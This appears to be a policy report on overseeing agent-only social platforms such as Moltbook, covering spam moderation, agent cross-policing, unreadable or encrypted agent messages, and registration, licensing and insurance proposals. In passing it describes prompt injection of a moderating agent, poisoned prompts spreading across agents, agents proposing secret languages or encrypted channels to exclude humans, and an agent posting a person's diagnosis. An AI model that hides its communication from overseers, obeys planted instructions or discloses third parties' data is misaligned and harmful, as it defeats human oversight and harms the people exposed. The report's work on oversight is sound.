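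On 14 February, Moltbook told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in its main community, "general". Zerhoudi and colleagues credit this rule with an 83% fall in such posts there, from 24,055 a day to 4,167. By their own figures, though, other posts there fell by about 79% at the same time, so the rule probably explains little of the initial drop. Cryptocurrency's share of posts in the community later fell to 15.1%, which is better evidence that the rule worked. But the share jumped to 53.1% in the week after 25 February.

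Deleting spam afterwards was more effective. Moltbook removed 51,019 of the 57,113 posts made on 9 February, or 89%, according to the learning-community paper. An operator can therefore clean up a flood of spam, but these deletions may have taken up to a week. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds, so other agents had plenty of time to read the spam before it was deleted. About 13% of the posts that Moltbook deleted over the whole period contained none of the study's spam keywords, and it is unclear whether they were harmful.

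Schlicht's moderating agent, Clawd Clawderberg, presumably did some of this work. A program can at least keep up with other programs. But there seems to be no public record of what Clawderberg removed or how often it was wrong. A moderator that reads every post is also exposed to prompt injection. Its work would count as human oversight only if a person regularly checked it, and Schlicht said he had no idea what it was doing.

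The maths puzzle meant to keep people out of Moltbook doesn't check the content of posts, but it may limit how many get through. A post stays "pending" until its agent solves the puzzle. In the week after 25 February, two thirds of posts were pending, up from 29% the week before. Total posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, but verified posts rose only from about 7,300 to 8,700, so the puzzle may have held back most of the increase. Zerhoudi and colleagues could still download the pending posts through Moltbook's public interface for programs, and agents may have been able to read them that way too.

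It is hard to say how moderation has changed under Meta. Zerhoudi and colleagues' data end on 9 March, the day before Meta confirmed the purchase, and Meta doesn't seem to have published figures on what it removes. The clearest change is that the terms now make owners solely responsible for their agents, which leaves much of the supervision to the owners. The operator still seems to apply its posting limits unevenly, since some accounts in Exame's sample posted far more often than the public limit allows.

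### Can agents police one another?

If people can't read everything, perhaps agents can warn one another. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* offers some evidence that they do. It compares replies to the 18.4% of posts that contain instruction-like wording, such as "run" or "should", with replies to the rest. It sorts 5,712 comments by keyword, counting those with phrases such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this" as objections.

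Most comments were neutral, and more approved than objected. But objections made up a larger share of comments on posts that gave instructions than on other posts. The researchers conclude that agents regulate one another selectively, even without human oversight.

This is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The paper calls the difference significant but shows the shares only in a chart and doesn't describe a statistical test. Its sample has one comment for every seven posts, but early posts on Moltbook averaged about 30 comments each, so the sample probably missed most replies. Matching keywords can also count agreement as objection. If one agent writes "you should never install unknown skills" and another replies "yes, that's risky", the method records an instruction and an objection to it.

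Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude the opposite, that agents don't enforce norms. They found only 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments, and the ten accounts with the most harmful content had received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Their software classed only 0.01% of replies as disagreement, but it was trained on human debates and may not detect the polite warnings that agents write.

The two studies are easier to reconcile if agents sometimes object in words but rarely vote against anything. The learning-community paper mentions a popular post complaining that Moltbook was broken, and agents mocking bland posts as the work of a "LinkedIn Molty". Such criticism has little effect on what the site shows.

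An objection doesn't prevent harm, because the post stays up. An agent that reads the post before the warning appears, or never opens the comments, may still follow it. The post's author probably won't see the warning either, since few authors return to their own threads. On Moltbook, posts with more comments also tended to have more upvotes, so objections might even draw attention to a dangerous post. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* acknowledges that it has no data on whether any agent carried out an instruction, so it can't show that a warning stopped an agent from doing so.

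*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) suggests that agents lack an institution that turns objections into consequences. Ruan checked the OpenClaw ecosystem against 64 functions drawn from a sociological theory of what keeps a society going, and found evidence that it had at most 19% of them. The exact score means little, because a forum could probably manage without some of the functions, such as those related to kinship. But the diagnosis fits Moltbook, where no one has to act when an agent complains about a post.

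### Messages that people can't read

Supervision requires that people understand what they read. In Moltbook's first days, this seemed to be under threat because agents in viral posts proposed a private language or encrypted channels that would exclude humans.

Harlan Stewart's check of the viral screenshots showed that people were involved in at least some of these posts. Astral Codex Ten interprets Eudaemon_0's campaign for its owner's messaging app as excessive loyalty, perhaps with some direct human control. Stewart told Fortune that Moltbook was probably a mix of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics that people had chosen.

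Proposing a secret language is also different from having one. Kahn explains that the Facebook chatbots of 2017 drifted away from English because their training rewarded successful bargains and gave them no reason to stay readable. One wrote "i i can i i i everything else" to mean that it would take three items and the other bot could have the rest. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they changed the training. Moltbook's agents don't learn this way, because posting doesn't retrain their models. But Kahn warns that agents that keep learning while they work together could develop codes that people struggle to read.

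Some researchers are moving away from text to make agents' communication more efficient. BBC Science Focus' *The world’s first AI-only social media is seriously weird* describes DroidSpeak, a Microsoft method that lets agents share their internal working memory. A person couldn't read such an exchange like a chat log. DroidSpeak works only between agents built on the same model, so it suits one company's team of agents better than a forum like Moltbook, where agents run on many models.

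Encryption is the more practical obstacle today. If agents use an end-to-end encrypted messenger, the operator can't sample the messages, scan them or delete harmful ones. It may still see which accounts are in contact and how often, which is enough to stop a flood of messages but not a leak of private information. However, an agent has to decrypt a message before its language model can use it, so the text is readable on the owner's machine and, if an outside company runs the model, by that company too. Encryption therefore shifts supervision from one operator to thousands of owners, many of whom don't read even their agents' public posts.

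Speed is a separate problem. The Financial Times article *Moltbook and the secret life of AI agents* (2026) gave the hypothetical example of agents negotiating supply contracts or booking travel, and cautioned that people might eventually be unable to follow such fast exchanges. Elia Zaitsev of the security firm CrowdStrike similarly told Big Technology that one poisoned prompt could spread through a swarm of agents "in seconds". But CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and Moltbook is usually slower because its checklist tells agents to visit every 30 minutes. Fast messages can also be read afterwards if somebody keeps them, so speed mainly takes away the chance to step in before another agent acts.

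### Reading first, reviewing later or switching off

Each of these methods secures a different part of human oversight.

| Method | Can people read it? | Can people stop it? | Does a person answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each message beforehand | Yes | Yes, before any agent sees it | The approver answers for the decision, but the owner may still be unknown |
| Reviewing logs afterwards | Yes, if someone keeps readable logs | Only further harm | Only if the log leads to a real person |
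| Halting the service | Not by itself | Yes, from that moment on | Not by itself |

The most complete form of supervision is to have a person approve every post before it is published. Moltbook could not have afforded this in February. It would be affordable now, but every post would have to wait for a reviewer, and reviewers who approve thousands of posts a day may stop paying attention. It would be cheaper to have software publish most posts immediately and hold the doubtful ones for a person to review.

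Reviewing logs is much easier because people can do it later. One person could read the 70,000 messages and files on the OpenAI agents' message board in about five working weeks, at ten seconds each. That is manageable, but the board was unsanctioned, so presumably nobody had the job of reading it. Logs are also unreliable when the accounts in them can't be trusted. Because of the open database that 404 Media reported in January, a log from that period may show which account posted something but not who was behind it.

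Halting the service requires no reading, but deciding to halt it depends on some form of reading, because somebody has to notice a problem first. Moltbook's February shutdown showed that a halt is possible, but it stops only the conversation on that site, and the agents keep anything they have already saved.

For Daniel, whose sister's agent mentioned his chemotherapy in a post, the timing of the review matters most. A person checking the post before it went up would probably see within ten seconds that it contained someone's medical details. A reviewer who found it the next morning could delete it and alert Ruth, but the agent that had saved it as a scheduling tip would still have his diagnosis and address, even if Moltbook then shut down for good.

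## What registration, licensing and monitoring have been proposed?

A reviewer who finds Daniel's diagnosis on Moltbook can warn Ruth only if somebody knows how to reach her. Registration would put Ruth or her agent on record. Licensing would be stricter, requiring the operator to get permission to run the platform.

Nobody seems to have published a licensing scheme for agent-only platforms. Most existing proposals would register agents or their owners so that agents can shop, bank or deal with government offices. How useful these proposals would be on a forum depends on who must register, who approves applications, what applicants must show and what happens after a breach. The cost to small experimenters also matters, since a student with one agent cannot pay for compliance staff.

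### Linking an agent to its owner

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that agents will need shared technical systems around them, much as websites need HTTPS, the protocol for secure connections. One such system would link an agent's actions to a particular person or company, which could build trust and discourage misuse. The July attack on Hugging Face made this more pressing. Investigators eventually traced the agents behind it to OpenAI, but future attacks could be harder to attribute, according to the newsletter AI Frontiers. The newsletter's proposals draw on an August workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and industry.

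*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) compares several kinds of identifier for AI agents, which differ in how much they reveal. The simplest, from a survey by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, shows only that an AI agent took part in something. Another resembles a business registration. Kevin Werbach, also a legal scholar, proposes tiers of registration. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would also record what the agent does, who is responsible for it, what data it can access and how autonomous it is. In return, those who deploy the agent would receive legal protections.

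The entry on data access would be the most useful one on Moltbook, because the site could refuse any agent registered as having access to email or private files. The site would still have to trust what Ruth entered, but a false entry would at least give a regulator grounds to act.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a stricter system. The responsible person would sign documents defining the agent's authority, and software would check each action against them before the agent took it. This would suit a purchasing agent with a $200 spending limit, but it would be much harder to apply to a forum post, because the software would have to detect that a sentence about what somebody does on Thursdays reveals an illness.

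World, an identity company that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, scans a person's iris to check that she has not signed up before, then gives her a digital credential called World ID. AgentKit, its toolkit for developers, lets her attach that credential to her agents. A website can then check that a real and unique person is behind an agent without learning her name. Moltbook could use this to limit each person to, say, five agents, which would have stopped anyone from registering hundreds of thousands.

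AgentKit would do much less for Daniel. It can show that somebody owns the agent that revealed his diagnosis, but it is designed not to identify the owner. People can also lend or sell their credentials, and many will reasonably refuse to have their eyes scanned to use a forum. Spain's data protection authority ordered the company to stop collecting the scans in March 2024.

### The privacy cost of naming every owner

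The simplest rule would require each agent's profile to show its owner's legal name. Daniel would then know whom to complain to, but strangers could also more easily work out that he is the brother mentioned in the post by Ruth's agent. The rule would also deter owners whose agents discuss politics or health, even if those agents do nothing wrong.

A milder rule would have the operator or a registry hold owners' names and release them only to a court or regulator. This would keep the names from the public, but the list would be a target for theft. Moltbook left open a database containing the details of about 17,000 owners. If the site had collected passports, intruders could have taken those as well.

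South Korea tried something similar with people in 2007, when it began requiring large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. In 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two popular services, Nate and Cyworld. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule a year later, partly because it saw little evidence that illegal posts had become less common.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes that agents disclose whom they act for and why, and that platforms disclose how they treat agents. Users would ordinarily be entitled to use services through an agent, and a platform that restricted agents would have to point to concrete or reasonably expected harms. This arrangement makes sense for an agent that books flights, but a Moltbook agent often has no purpose to declare except taking part, and Moltbook is already open to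 agents. Requiring evidence of harm would still be a useful test for any new rule, including one that requires owners to be named.

### The AI AGENT Act in the United States

The most detailed registration scheme is in the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a bill by Senator Mark Warner of Virginia. The bill mainly aims to promote competition and would require platforms with more than 50 million American customers to let people use them through agents "on the same terms as a user". Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* describes the bill as consumer protection for online commerce and as the first proposed federal law to deal with the power of AI agents.

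Warner's draft of 29 June sets out registration as follows:

1. Whoever operates or offers an agent registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before the agent uses a large platform's interface. The FTC may accept self-attestation, which means the provider's own statement that it complies. A person who runs an agent only for herself also counts as a provider.
2. The FTC, or an outside certification body that it recognises, evaluates the registration within 180 days.
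3. If an outside body certifies the provider, the law presumes that it complies unless somebody shows otherwise.
4. The FTC can remove a provider that breaks the rules, or whose agent does. Platforms may shut out agents whose providers have not registered, and fines count each affected user as a separate violation.

The draft doesn't seem to require a newly registered agent to wait for its evaluation, so an agent could operate for months having only filed a form. The certifiers' independence is also limited. A certifier may not earn most of its revenue from any single provider or platform, but it could earn all of it from the industry as a whole. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because they were paid by the firms whose products they rated.

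The duties are stronger than the entry check. An agent may share personal data only as far as its task reasonably requires. It must keep real-time records of its actions and show them to its user on request, except any the user has told it to delete. Terms of service cannot waive these duties. Breaking an FTC rule can cost a little over $50,000 per violation, so a breach affecting 1,000 users could in theory cost more than $50 million. A hobbyist who is her agent's only user would probably face a single violation.

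On the most natural reading, the bill doesn't cover Moltbook, which has about 214,000 verified agents and far fewer than 50 million American customers. But the bill's definition of a large platform doesn't make entirely clear whether the 50 million customers must belong to the service itself or to the company that provides it. If the company's total counts, Moltbook might qualify because Meta owns it, and every American who owns an agent might then have to register before it could post there. Courts would probably reject this reading, since the bill aims to open up the biggest services.

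The bill could still apply to Ruth's agent because of where it got Daniel's details. If her email provider is large enough and the agent reads her mail through the new interface, the agent's duties cover what it does with that data afterwards. The draft defines user data as information linkable to "a specific person", who apparently need not be the user, so Daniel's diagnosis seems to count. Managing Ruth's calendar did not require telling strangers about the diagnosis, so her agent would have broken the Act by posting it on the forum, even though the Act does not regulate the forum itself.

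This protection has a large gap. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, an American law firm, the bill does not address an agent that controls its user's browser and deals with a platform as if it were the user. OpenClaw agents can work this way, and they can also read mail stored on the owner's computer. One clause covers dealings between agents, but it only stops an agent from passing its user's authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission. It doesn't restrict ordinary conversation, which transfers no authority. The firm adds that the bill leaves open who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake or follows a planted instruction.

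Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to the official record. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January, he will have to introduce it again in the next Congress, when his party, the Democrats, will control both houses. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is still unclear what form Congress's work on AI will take, and that states may move faster.

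### National registries in Estonia and Singapore

Estonia's government has drafted a law on "agent codes", according to ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*. A person could register an extra code for her agent, and a central database would show whom the agent acts for. Registration would be voluntary. The government had planned to include companies and let one person register several agents, but for now it has limited the plan to private individuals, with one agent each.

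Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, called the draft dangerous in 11 pages of comments. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said that registration achieves nothing unless agents also have authentication as secure as an Estonian ID card. Moltbook's January breach supports his argument, because under a registry with equally weak security, a thief with a copied API key could have made Ruth answerable for the thief's posts.

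No ministry approved the draft by the deadline. The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, replied that technical work was proceeding in parallel and that a law imposing no obligations would harm nobody. She hoped the changes would reach parliament by early November. Even if the plan works, people who use agents for fraud will not volunteer for a code. A forum could refuse agents without a code, but that would exclude everyone outside Estonia.

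Singapore is exploring whether the internet's domain name system could identify agents, as Biometric Update's *Singapore explores internet domain system to identify and track AI agents* reports. The system translates names such as example.com into the addresses computers use. Whoever controls a domain also controls the names beneath it, so a company could vouch for its agents by listing them under its own domain. In October, GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google demonstrated a method, developed with Singapore's media and technology regulator, for verifying agents during transactions across platforms.

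A member of parliament, Tin Pei Ling, has also proposed a national registry that would link agents to accountable organisations and to their permitted activities. The minister Jasmin Lau explained the reason for such work: "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us." The approach suits companies better than private owners, because most private owners have no domain. But domain names offer a precedent for protecting privacy, because registrars collect holders' details and, since 2018, have mostly kept private individuals' names out of public listings.

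### De Mooy's plan for monitoring

Registering every agent would not reveal whether agents were gradually becoming more alike, or copying bad habits from one another. De Mooy is mainly concerned with this kind of change. She proposes four measures, which fall mostly on the companies that develop models:

- Developers would have to disclose which models' outputs they used to train a new model.
- They would document how each model tends to reason, converse and refuse requests, so that others could notice changes.
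- Regulators or groups of organisations would watch for patterns across many models, as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.
- Developers would have to show that they use varied training sources, evaluators and methods of alignment, especially when they sell to governments.

The first measure would show which developers had trained on Moltbook posts, but it could not show exactly which models wrote them, because the site's agents use many models and their owners can switch between them. The second measure would help researchers less on Moltbook than in a laboratory, because an owner can greatly change an agent's behaviour by editing one personality file.

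Monitoring across models is the most practical of the four measures on a public forum. Researchers already download Moltbook's posts, and a regulator could do the same with personal details removed, but it would still not see private channels. Ashery and colleagues' letter game gives some support to the fourth measure, because the bias grew among copies of the same model, but they did not test whether mixing models would have prevented it.

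De Mooy suggests no penalties and doesn't ask owners to register, so her plan would place almost no burden on hobbyists. It also would not have closed Moltbook's open database or stopped the post about Daniel. She intends the measures for patterns that no single agent's behaviour reveals, and somebody would still have to deal with ordinary failures like these.

She illustrates the need for them with Anthropic's letter to Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw. In her account, people were running agents on unsecured machines, and Anthropic responded by giving Steinberger days to rename the project and end any association with Claude, or face legal action. It also refused to let the old web addresses redirect to the new name. She argues that Anthropic dealt with one product while the risky software kept spreading.

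The letter is weak evidence of how AI companies respond to dangers that spread between systems, though De Mooy's proposals don't depend on it. Anthropic complained about its trademark because "Clawdbot" sounds like Claude, and a company can make that complaint about safe software. Changing the name was never likely to contain a security risk.

### Logs and official frameworks

*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) proposes a shorter list of duties. Every hosted agent would need a log of its actions that nobody can alter, and a way to refer a problem to a person. Regulated industries could add stricter requirements. A permanent log would help investigators, but if it contained the full text of posts, it would also keep Daniel's diagnosis forever. The log could instead store a digital fingerprint of each post, with the text kept separately so that it could be deleted. This would be hard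 to enforce on OpenClaw because it runs on its owners' machines.

Official frameworks for agents mostly give advice, and two documents published in January 2026 create neither a register nor a licence. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* asks organisations to limit risks before deployment, keep people accountable, add technical controls and help users understand their responsibilities. The UK Information Commissioner's Office wrote in its early views on agentic AI that organisations remain responsible for how their agents handle personal data.

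The American standards agency NIST has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which includes work on identifying agents and controlling what they may do. NIST's standards are voluntary, but Warner's bill would give them a legal role. The bill would require NIST to identify or write standards within 180 days for checking an agent's identity and registration, and for withdrawing its authority in real time. A forum could use the same methods even if the bill did not cover it.

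Ruan argues that frameworks like these suit agents inside one organisation, where somebody is in charge. He examined five, including those from NIST, Singapore and the EU, and concluded that an ecosystem that followed all of them would still lack institutions that work together. His own design has sixteen institutions, with functions such as enforcing rules, settling disputes and preserving shared values. He accepts that deceptive agents will try to get around them, so he wants economic penalties and cryptographic enforcement as well as norms. Sixteen institutions is a lot for a forum, and Moltbook could get much of the benefit from one body that hears complaints and can suspend an agent.

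### Sandboxes and insurance

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a new system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. The EU AI Act requires member states to provide such sandboxes for AI. If a company follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities will not fine it for breaking the Act, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. Small firms can generally take part for free.

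A sandbox could suit a new agent forum. The operator might first run the site with a few hundred agents that have invented owners, as Priyanshu and colleagues did in their simulation, and invite researchers to attack it before real agents join. But most of Moltbook is an ordinary website, so it may not qualify for a sandbox meant for AI systems. Participation is also voluntary, and a developer in a hurry to launch would probably skip it.

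Compulsory insurance would put more pressure on careless owners and operators. In 2020, the European Parliament asked for a law requiring operators of high-risk AI to carry liability insurance. The European Commission left this requirement out of its later proposal on AI liability, which it withdrew in 2025. For agent-only platforms, the duty to insure could fall on each owner or on the operator. An insurer might charge Ruth less if her agent had no access to her email, which would give her a reason to remove that access.

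However, liability insurance pays only when somebody is liable, and there may be nobody liable for an accusation that an agent invented. It also doesn't help victims when nobody can find the agent's owner. British motor insurers deal with a similar problem by jointly funding the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. Operators could pay into a similar fund for harm caused by unclaimed agents.

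Insurance premiums would be hard to set because nobody has counted how often agents reveal details about third parties. Insurers would either guess or refuse cover. A premium for every agent might cost a student more than her experiment is worth to her. Insuring the operator would be simpler, but the premium might still force a free forum run by one hobbyist to close.

### What would a licence for agent-only platforms need?

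Lifeboat Foundation's *AI social platforms like Moltbook are potential accelerators of existential risk* comes closest to proposing a regulatory regime for these platforms. It argues that regulators should treat them more like critical infrastructure, with audits and the power to revoke permissions and freeze or roll back whole populations of agents. Moltbook can freeze accounts, but it cannot roll back agents whose memories are on their owners' computers. Meta might be able to roll back its Muse agents if it hosts them itself. The article doesn't specify who would need permission or what they would have to prove.

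The contents of a workable licence are therefore a matter of inference from what has gone wrong so far. It would probably apply to the operator, since Moltbook has one operator and many thousands of owners. It would cover only services open to unrelated owners' agents, which would leave out university simulations and companies' internal teams. A data protection authority could issue it in Europe and the FTC in the United States, with outside auditors doing the technical checks. The operator would have to show several things:

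- An outside tester has tried to read and alter the database, including private messages.
- Every agent that posts has an owner whom the operator can contact, and the owner's name stays private unless a court or regulator needs it.
- A named person approves changes to the checklist that agents fetch, and the operator publishes each version.
- The operator can halt posting, delete a post from its own records and alert the owners whose agents downloaded it. It has practised doing this.

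A licence that applied only to large platforms and gave them two months to comply would have come too late for Moltbook. It had more than 32,000 agents within two days, and Wiz found its open database the day after that. One solution is to make every operator register and run an automated security scan before opening, then require the full licence once a platform reaches a set number of active agents. A scan might well have caught Moltbook's faulty database setting, but it would not have caught the post about Daniel.

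Penalties should start small enough that a regulator would use them. The regulator might first order an operator to fix the fault and admit no new agents until it does, then suspend posting, and finally revoke the licences of operators that repeatedly ignore orders. An unsecured database would justify immediate suspension. Smaller forums would need only the registration form and the scan. If they grew, they would also have to pay for an outside test, which Meta could easily afford but a hobbyist might not.

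A licence would also face legal obstacles that registration might avoid. American courts are suspicious of laws that require permission before people publish. In *Lovell v. City of Griffin* (1938), the Supreme Court struck down a city's rule requiring a permit to hand out leaflets. A licence based on fixed security requirements would have a better chance of surviving a court challenge than one that let officials judge what agents say. In the EU, the e-commerce directive of 2000 stops member states from requiring prior authorisation specifically for online services, so a licence would probably need new EU legislation.

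### The proposals compared

The last row is the inferred licence, and the others are existing schemes or proposals.

| Proposal | Who must register or be licensed? | Who decides? | What must they show? | What follows a breach? | Cost to small experimenters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act | Providers of agents that use very large platforms, including people who run their own | FTC and outside certifiers | Compliance with duties on data, care and records, at first perhaps by their own statement | Removal from the register, loss of access, fines | A form even for one agent, but only for large platforms |
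| Werbach's standard tier | The agent, through whoever deploys it | A registry | Function, responsible party, data access and autonomy | Presumably loss of the legal protections | Low if registration is cheap |
| World's AgentKit | Owners, if a site requires it | World issues the credential and the site sets the rules | That the owner is a unique person | The site can block her agents | An iris scan |
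| Estonia's agent code | Nobody: private owners may register one agent | The state | Whom the agent acts for | Unclear | Very low |
| Registry proposed in Singapore | Agents, through accountable organisations | Not settled | Who is accountable and what the agent may do | Not settled | Unknown |
| De Mooy's four measures | Nobody: model developers disclose information | Regulators or groups of organisations | Training lineage, behaviour patterns and diversity | No penalty proposed | Almost none for owners, more for small developers |
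| Log and human contact | Nobody: every hosted agent must have both | Not settled | An unalterable log and a route to a person | Not settled | Storage and somebody's time |
| Guidance from Singapore, the UK and NIST | Nobody | Each organisation, within existing law | Nothing in advance | Nothing under the guidance itself | Time to read and apply it |
| EU sandbox | Nobody: companies may apply | A national authority | A plan for supervised testing | Suspension of testing or loss of protection from fines | Usually free for small firms |
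| Compulsory insurance | Owners or operators | Insurers, under rules set by law | Proof of cover | A penalty for having no cover, and higher premiums after claims | Possibly prohibitive |
| Platform licence (inferred) | Operators of large open platforms, while small ones register | A data protection authority or the FTC | Security, reachable owners, control of the checklist and a tested way to stop | An order to fix the fault, then suspension, then loss of the licence | A form and an automated scan until the platform grows |
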